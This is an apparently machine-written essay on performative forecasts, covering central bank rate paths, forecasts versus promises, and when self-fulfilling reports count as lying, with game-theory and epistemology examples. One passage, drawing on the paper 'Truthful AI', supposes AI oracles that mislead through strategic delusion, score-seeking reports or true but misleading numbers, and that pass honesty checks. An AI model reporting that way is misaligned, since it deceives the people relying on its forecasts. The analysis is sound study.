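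A central bank's published rate path can move market expectations without bringing them closer to the path, as happened in Norway in March 2026. Norges Bank kept its rate at 4% and published a path that rose to between 4.25% and 4.5% by the end of the year. MNI's *Norges Bank Review* (2026) reports that before the decision, market prices already implied a rise of about 0.64 percentage points by then, to about 4.64%. Afterwards, a market rate for the months around the turn of the year rose another 0.06 points, further from the published path. On 1 April, MojaNorwegia's *Norges Bank says one thing, the market another* (2026) reported that traders thought up to three rises were possible.

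Norges Bank had raised its path since December, and traders may have paid more attention to that change than to the path's level. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because market rates include compensation for risk and reflect the small chance of large increases. MNI's analysts thought traders were more likely to have priced in too many rises than too few. A Riksbank speech treats similar gaps in Sweden as normal because people still expected inflation to stay near the target.

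The Riksbank's *Good experiences of the repo-rate path*, a 2017 review, judged the practice a success but conceded that the rate forecasts had "not been particularly accurate". In MNI's *Norges' Forecast Rate Shifts Too Predictable*, the economist Leif Anders Thorsrud makes the more serious criticism that he can predict how Norges Bank will revise its path. If today's information shows that the next path will be 0.2 points lower, an honest forecaster would lower today's path by that much. Predictable revisions therefore suggest that the published path isn't the bank's best forecast, even if nobody intends to mislead. Market forecasts are not obviously better. Taylor says the market curve has been a very poor predictor of British and American rates for at least 20 years.

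Accuracy is an odd test for a rate path, though, because the bank could pass it by following the path whatever happened to the economy. Some misses occur because the bank rightly responded to news. Errors in the inflation forecasts are more informative. Bernanke compared forecasts made one year ahead and found these typical errors (root mean squared errors, in percentage points).

| Central bank | Rate assumption | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
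|---|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank | Own path | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Own path | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Riksbank | Own path | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of England | Market path | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| ECB | Market path | 0.67 | 4.99 |

The Riksbank had the smallest error in the calm years and the largest in the inflation surge, so neither convention has a clear advantage in the table. The comparison is a weak test because the countries faced different shocks, and because changes in the policy rate have limited effects on inflation within a year. Large errors also don't necessarily mean poor forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks despite their recent errors.

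### When an announcement is a promise

The Riksbank has described its interest-rate path as "a forecast, not a promise", and Norges Bank warns that its rate may depart from the path if the economy develops differently than expected. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, call such announcements Delphic, because the central bank only forecasts, like the oracle at Delphi. In an Odyssean announcement, the bank commits itself to a future action, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

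The Bank of England gave Delphic guidance in February 2026, when its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) stated that "on the basis of the current evidence" the bank's interest rate, then 3.75%, was likely to fall further. In November the bank raised the rate to 4%. The forecast was wrong, but the bank hadn't broken a promise, because energy prices had changed the evidence.

Odyssean guidance is most useful when the policy rate is near zero and the bank can't cut it much further. Suppose the rate is zero this year and inflation, in percent, is 2 − 0.5e, where e is the rate people expect next year. Next year the economy will have recovered, and a rate of 2% will produce inflation of 2%. Each percentage point the bank sets the rate below 2% adds half a point to next year's inflation. The bank wants to minimize the sum of the squared differences between inflation and 2% over the two years. Its best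 promise is to set next year's rate at 1%.

| Case | Rate people expect | Rate the bank sets | Inflation this year | Inflation next year | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| Promise believed and kept | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Promise believed and broken | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Promise disbelieved but kept | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2.5% | 1.25 |

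The promise helps only if people believe it. Once they have acted on it, the bank does better by breaking it, and people who foresee this won't believe the promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (2012), the conference draft of the paper by Campbell and colleagues, explains that a central bank will always be tempted to break any promise to depart from its usual policy rule, because that rule describes what the bank prefers to do.

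The Riksbank published its path partly to steer expectations, but that alone didn't make its forecast a promise. Whether a forecast is a promise depends on why the bank will do what it announced. In the invented country with a rate of 3%, the bank planned to set 5% because that would bring inflation to its target, and it could drop the plan if the economy changed. In the example with a rate of zero, the bank will set 1% next year only because it said so. It can therefore truthfully forecast 1% only if it has promised to set that rate and intends to keep the promise.

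Some announcements are hard to classify as forecasts or promises. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have both linked future rate decisions to a specific level of unemployment. Such an announcement is a forecast if the bank would have waited for that level anyway, and a promise if it would otherwise have acted sooner.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of announcement can lead listeners to opposite conclusions about the economy. If a central bank says that rates will stay low for two years, people who hear a promise have reason to expect a stronger economy, while people who hear a forecast may conclude that the bank expects a weak one. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (2016) studied how private forecasters responded when Federal Reserve announcements moved expected interest rates. It attributes the responses that had seemed puzzling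 entirely to Delphic guidance.

In the published version, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) estimate that the Federal Reserve would have done better in the first years after the financial crisis by following its usual rule than by giving the guidance it did. From late 2011, after the Fed had begun to tie its guidance to calendar dates, its Odyssean guidance appears to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to target.

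## What each report asserts, and when it deceives

A bare probability is ambiguous, just as a central bank's announcement of a 1% rate may be a forecast or a promise. When the water utility's engineer announces "60%", she may mean the chance of a shortage now that residents have heard her, the chance if she had kept quiet, or only that she wants them to fix their taps. Whether she deceives them depends on which of these she means, whether she believes it, and what they think she means.

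| Announcement | What the engineer believes | What residents will probably believe | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (counterfactual) | The chance would have been 60% if she had kept quiet | The chance is 60% | 30% |
| 40% (fixed-point) | The chance is 40% now that residents have heard her | The chance is 40% | 40% |
| 42.5% (score-optimal) | Announcing 42.5% will earn her the best score | The chance is 42.5% | 38.75% |
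| 100% (welfare-optimal) | Announcing 100% will do the most good | A shortage is certain | 10% |

In three of the four rows, the residents end up believing something false while the engineer believes something true, but that alone doesn't make her a liar.

### Lying, misleading and being mistaken

On the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Some philosophers don't require the intent to deceive, because a witness can lie in court while knowing that nobody will believe him. A speaker misleads by saying something true and letting hearers infer something false. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that hearers assume a speaker is trying to be relevant and informative, and fill in whatever would make the remark so. If a tenant asks about damp and the landlord replies that he painted the walls last month, she will infer that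 the walls are dry, though he hasn't said so.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish three properties. An AI system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. They would hold AI systems to truthfulness first because it is hard to establish what a system believes. A rule that required only honesty could also encourage "strategic delusion", in which a system that gains from saying something false comes to believe it and so still counts as honest.

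A forecasting system could be mistaken about its own influence. Suppose an oracle has learned how dry the reservoir is but doesn't know that people act on its forecasts. It honestly announces the 60% it believes, but the announcement becomes false once people hear it and respond. A developer who wanted alarming forecasts could leave the oracle ignorant of its influence, and it would still pass every honesty check.

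A truthfulness check would catch the error only if the evaluators estimated the chance as it stands after the announcement. For a claim about next year's weather, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators form their own best estimate and compare it with the system's. With the water forecast, evaluators would fail the oracle if they estimated the chance after the announcement, which is 30%, but pass it if they used the earlier chance of 60%.

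The score-optimal report is harder to classify. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The engineer picks 42.5% for her own benefit and knows it is too high, but the score she wants to maximize also rewards accuracy. By the ordinary definition she is lying, because she hopes residents will believe a number she doesn't believe herself. Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, so under their standard her penalty would probably be light.

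Neither definition covers the worst harm at the bank. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of a run is truthful, honest and not deluded, but she may have ruined a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10%. Evans and colleagues chose to judge statements by their content rather than their effects, because tracing the effects is difficult and expensive. That is sensible for most statements, but performative forecasts are dangerous because of their effects.

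### Labelling the counterfactual report

If the engineer gives a counterfactual report without labelling it, saying only that the chance of a shortage is 60%, residents hear a claim about this summer, and that claim is false. A partly labelled report, such as "this morning we put the chance at 60%", is true but misleading. Residents will assume that the figure is still current, because otherwise there would be little point in telling them.

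She might reply that she was sincere, because she did believe 60% when she began to speak. *You should believe and desire what would be best* (Roth, 2026) gives an example that shows why this isn't enough. You are investigating a murder, and all the evidence points to your friend Artie, who did it. You can't bring yourself to believe this, and you know that you can't. The statement "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it" is true and well supported, but it would become false if you believed it. The engineer's evidence supports a similar statement, "the chance is 60%, and nobody has announced a forecast". She can believe this in private, since her private beliefs don't affect how much water people save, but announcing it makes both halves false.

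The best objection to requiring a label is that the audience may already understand what it would say. The doctor who warned her patient of a heart attack within ten years could have left out "unless you change your habits", and he would still have understood it. In a town where the utility had always published counterfactual reports, 60% without a label would mislead nobody. So the forecaster needs a label only when some of her audience would misunderstand the report without it, but a mass audience usually includes such people. Ministers reading Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths could see in the text that it assumed no response, while someone who saw the number in a headline might not know that. A forecaster who expects newspapers to cut the label can't excuse herself by pointing out that she wrote one.

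### A true number can still mislead

If a single unlabelled number is still exactly right once people have heard it, it is by definition a fixed-point report, the kind that Oesterheld and colleagues count as honest. The claim that only such a report stays true is therefore correct, but limited. There may be no such number, as in Hudson's intensive-care unit. And if residents accept a forecast that is right to within five points, the engineer can announce anything from about 37% to 43%, including the score-optimal 42.5%.

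A more serious objection is that a fixed-point report can mislead while being true. A depositor who reads that a run is 90% likely will assume that the forecaster has found something wrong with the bank, because people normally take a forecast as evidence of facts the forecaster discovered, not facts she produced. She hasn't told the depositor that a forecast of 10% would have been just as true of the same bank on the same day. Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also means not using true statements to mislead. They think the broad kind is desirable but too vague to enforce. The 90% forecast is truthful only in the narrow sense.

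Replacing the probability with a flat statement doesn't help. Roth mentions a proposal by the philosopher D. J. Barnett that you may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if you asserted it. Suppose "sufficiently likely" means 90%, and readers treat a flat statement as a forecast of 0% or 100%. The newspaper may then say either that there will be a run, which would make a run 94.6% likely, or that there won't be one, which would make a quiet week 91.9% likely.

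Evans and colleagues suggest that users can protect themselves through "truthfulness amplification", which means asking follow-up questions such as whether an independent auditor would judge that the system had been misleading them. A depositor could ask whether another number would also have come true, and a truthful oracle would have to say yes or decline to answer. But the response function f describes readers who saw only "90%". Readers who learn that 10% would also have come true may react differently, which may make 90% incorrect. The oracle would have to find a statement that stayed true with the disclosure included. Asking the oracle why it chose 90% is less promising. Evans and colleagues concede that without tools for inspecting a system, evaluators could check its statements about itself only through indirect evidence, which would often be insufficient.

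### Announcements chosen for their results

An engineer who announces a 100% chance of a shortage but expects a 10% chance is lying on the ordinary definition, even if her motive is kind. She has two obvious ways to keep the good result without lying. She can report the best fixed point, much as a central bank publishes a rate path that it means to follow. Or she can stop forecasting and ask people to save as much water as they would if a shortage were certain. A request can't be false, though it still implies that the utility has a good reason for making it.

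An outcome-optimizing report can also be sincere without being a fixed point or a recommendation. The engineer could publish "60% if nobody saves water" because that true statement alarms people more than 40% does. Only when the report is a single unlabelled probability does sincerity require one of those two cases. Once the forecaster can add conditions, she can pursue results by choosing which truths to tell, and we have to ask whether her selection misleads. If she leaves out that the chance of a shortage would be 10% if everyone saved as much as possible, some residents may conclude that a shortage is coming whatever they do.

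### Beliefs that change their own truth

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about belief. If accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good as a belief, should people adopt whichever beliefs will turn out most accurate, counting the effects of holding them? Hilary Greaves tested this idea in 2013 with cases in which a person's confidence changes the facts.

In "Promotion", Alice's insecure boss prefers modest employees, and she can't hide what she thinks. If her confidence that he will promote her is x, the chance that he does is 1 − x. In "Leap", Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In the third case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, while ten more children, imps who can read her mind, wait in a summerhouse. If her confidence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 −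 x/2 chance of coming out to play.

| Case | Confidence that fits the evidence once held | Most accurate confidence, counting its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | Anything from 0% to 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Imps (the child in front of Emily) | 100% | 0% |

The promotion case resembles the water town. If Alice is 70% confident, her chance is 30%, and if she lowers her confidence to 30%, her chance rises to 70%. Only 50% confidence matches the chance it produces. It is also the most accurate answer, because her expected squared error, 1 − 3x + 3x², is smallest there. But it doesn't give her the best chance of promotion, which would be guaranteed if she were certain she wouldn't get it.

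In Leap every degree of confidence is a fixed point, so following the evidence doesn't determine how confident Bob should be. If his confidence is x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1. An accuracy-maximizer will therefore be certain of success or certain of failure, and indifferent between the two. William James described a stranded climber in the same position in the nineteenth century: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself". A climber who doubts is also right, because his doubt makes him fall. Like the forecaster at the mayor's election, the climber needs something other than accuracy to choose between the two beliefs.

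The two theories differ completely on the imps example. If Emily believes her eyes, she is right about the child in front of her, but her best forecast for each of the ten others is 50%, so her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that the child in front of her isn't there, all ten others come out. She can be certain that they will, so her total error is 1, all of it from her false belief about the first child. To most people it seems irrational to adopt a false belief in order to reduce total error. Greaves argued that theories which rank beliefs by the accuracy they lead to can't explain why.

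Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that she counted too few beliefs. Anyone certain of eleven separate claims is also committed to views about their combinations. If Emily takes the bribe, she has to be certain that the first child is absent while the other ten are playing, which is false. She would be completely right about half of the propositions that can be built from the eleven claims and completely wrong about the other half. Her average squared error would be 0.5, about twice what it would be if she trusted her eyes.

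The reply partly carries over to forecasting. A client who scored an oracle only on a published list of eleven numbers would be offering it the imps' bribe, and scoring the combinations as well would remove that bribe. Joyce and Weatherson note that meteorologists commonly score rain forecasts day by day, as such a client would. But they add that smaller bribes may remain, such as one that rewards Emily for cutting her confidence only from a half to a quarter. The reply doesn't help in the bank case, because a single yes-or-no event has no further combinations to score, and forecasting a run with certainty still scores best.

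Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, separate the act of adopting a belief from the state of holding it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. Acts are like the list, since they are good insofar as they make the world fit what we want. Beliefs are like the notes, so causing the world to match them doesn't make them better. Taking the bribe is thus an effective act for someone who wants only accuracy, but it leaves Emily in an irrational state, because she would know that someone certain of all eleven children had a more accurate picture than she did.

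This distinction is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that steering is wrong. The engineer's belief is a state, and her evidence settles what she should expect to happen after each announcement she could make. Her announcement is an act, and on Konek and Levinstein's account, acts are good or bad because of their effects, so their argument doesn't rule out announcing 100%. The objection has to be that residents think the announcement reports what she expects, when she chose it to bring about an outcome.

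Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, rejects any ranking of beliefs by the good they lead to, because it permits implausible trade-offs. Joyce and Weatherson quote him as saying that whether a belief promotes true beliefs about other matters is irrelevant to its own standing. According to Roth, Richard Pettigrew instead accepts that people should sometimes take the bribe, and explains the contrary intuition as a rule of thumb, "follow the evidence", that usually works. Roth answers that this rule would also approve of believing "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it", which seems terrible to everyone.

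Roth's own view is that you should believe whatever would be best if you believed it, but a belief doesn't count as better because it causes other good beliefs. (Roth calls this view Counterfactualism, but it has little to do with counterfactual reports.) One advantage is that following the advice doesn't change it. By contrast, the engineer got a new answer each time she followed the rule of announcing whatever she currently believed.

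The restriction blocks the imps' bribe, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from steering the event she is forecasting. If the best belief is the one most likely to match its own chance, the parallel rule for announcements gives 40% in the water town. If the best belief is the one with the smallest expected squared error, the rule gives 42.5%, and that advice also stays the same after she follows it. The rule's answer therefore depends on what makes a belief good. Roth lists falsity and a lack of supporting evidence as ways for a belief to be bad, but doesn't choose a measure.

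### Exaggeration when people know about it

The case for outcome-optimizing reports is that they can prevent harm. In the water town, announcing 100% instead of 40% prevents about 30 shortages in a hundred summers. If people die in shortages, the engineer who insists on 40% is letting some of them die to keep the forecast accurate.

The main weakness of that argument is that it treats the response function f as fixed, when people's response to a forecast depends partly on what they think the forecaster is trying to do. The function f describes residents who take a forecast at face value. Once they realize that the utility announces 100% every May, they learn nothing from the announcement about this particular summer, and they will save roughly what they would have saved without it.

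In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information gets through when hearers discount messages in this way. They studied cheap talk, which is messages that are free to send and commit nobody to anything. Suppose that each spring the utility learns how dry the summer will be, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Residents want to save an amount of water equal to the dryness, and the utility wants them to save 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the amount saved and the amount it wants.

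If residents believed everything, a utility that saw a dryness of 0.5 would announce 0.6. Residents who know this subtract 0.1, so the utility adds 0.2, and residents subtract that too. Near the top of the scale the exaggeration runs out of room, and very different summers produce the same announcement. The most informative arrangement that can last has only two messages:

- "Mild" means a dryness below 0.3, and residents save 0.15.
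- "Dry" means a dryness above 0.3, and residents save 0.65.

At 0.3, the utility wants residents to save 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer the wrong message. It does better with "mild" below 0.3 and with "dry" above it.

The residents' average loss is about 0.031, but it would be zero if reports were exact and honest. The utility's average loss is about 0.041, roughly four times the 0.01 it would lose if it always told the truth and residents believed it. It loses more because it wants residents to save slightly more than they wish to. If it wanted them to save 0.25 more than they wish, no message could be informative. If the gap were only 0.01, up to seven different messages could be.

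In the model, residents know exactly what the utility wants and reason flawlessly about it. Real audiences may take years to realize that a forecaster exaggerates, and a trusted forecaster can probably exaggerate once, in an emergency, and succeed. This is the strongest argument for a well-meant false warning. But such a warning works because earlier honest forecasts built trust, and it leaves less trust for the next forecaster who has an urgent and true warning.

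### A warning rule that everyone knows

Discounting doesn't remove all influence. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow also let the sender commit, before she learns the facts, to a rule for what she will say, and her hearers know the rule.

Suppose that one storm in five is severe and has a 60% chance of flooding a town. The others are moderate and have a 10% chance. Residents leave their homes if they think the chance of a flood is at least 30%. The forecaster can tell which kind of storm is coming, and she wants people to leave for both kinds. Her warnings affect whether people are home during a flood, but not whether the flood happens.

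| Rule | Storms in which people leave | Storms in which a flood catches them at home |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn, or always warn | 0% | 20% |
| Warn of severe storms only | 20% | 8% |
| Warn of severe storms and a random 37.5% of moderate ones | 50% | 5% |

Under the last rule, a hundred storms lead to 50 warnings, 20 for severe storms and 30 for moderate ones. Twelve of the severe storms and three of the moderate ones cause floods, so a warning means a 30% chance of a flood, just enough to make people leave. Residents know all this and believe nothing false. The rule also can't make them more fearful on average, because they think the chance is 30% half the time and 10% the other half, which averages to the true rate of 20%.

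Whether the forecaster is lying now depends on her wording. If she says "there is a 30% chance of a flood tonight" when she knows that the storm is moderate, she is saying something she believes is false, even though her warnings are perfectly calibrated and residents' beliefs are as accurate as the rule allows. If she says "this storm meets our criteria for a warning, and 30% of such storms cause a flood", she is telling the truth but withholding part of what she knows. Both sentences have the same effect on residents who know the rule.

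The arrangement fails if she can't commit to it. When a moderate storm approaches, she will always want to warn residents, just as a central bank is tempted to break a promise once people have acted on it. Residents who expect her to give in will assume every storm has a 20% chance of flooding and stay home even in severe ones. A published rule, with someone to audit whether she follows it, could prevent this.

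The rule with extra warnings catches fewer people in floods, but it leaves residents worse off by their own standards than warning of severe storms alone. If a flood at home counts as a loss of 1, their 30% threshold implies that leaving counts as a loss of 0.3. Warning of severe storms alone then gives an average loss of 0.14 per storm. Adding the extra warnings raises it to 0.20, the same as having no forecasts at all, because the unnecessary evacuations cancel the whole benefit of forecasting. A forecaster who thinks that leaving counts as a loss of only 0.05 will calculate 0.09 without the extra warnings and 0.075 with them, and so prefer to issue them. She and the residents agree about every probability and disagree only about how bad it is for the residents to spend a night in a school hall.

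### Whether hearers agreed to the rule

Consent could settle that disagreement, but it often makes the steering either useless or unnecessary. If residents vote for a policy of announcing 100% every year, they will know to ignore the number. If storm-town residents come to share the forecaster's view of evacuation, they will leave at a 10% risk, so she can tell them plainly which kind of storm is coming.

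It matters more when people distrust their future selves. Residents who expect to be lazy on the night may vote in advance for extra warnings. Similarly, patients in a drug trial agree that some of them will get a placebo without learning which. They consent to the rule, not to a particular deception, and the rule works even though they know about it. The storm rule passes this test, unlike the annual announcement of 100%.

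If a town has actually voted for counterfactual reports, its residents also know what 60% means, so the utility can publish the number without a label. It is less clear what follows if residents only could have chosen the norm, or would have if asked. That may show that the norm is reasonable, but it doesn't inform them of what the number means. Residents who would have approved of counterfactual reports but have never heard of them will still read 60% as the chance of a shortage this summer.

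The forecast also affects people who never hear it. Depositors who don't read the newspaper lose their savings along with those who do, and a reader who dislikes the newspaper's policy gains little by cancelling her subscription if her neighbours go on reading. Even if all the depositors consented to fixed-point reports, they would still have to agree on which of 10%, 60% and 90% they wanted to read. If they could all agree on 10% and rely on one another to act on it, they would hardly need the forecast.
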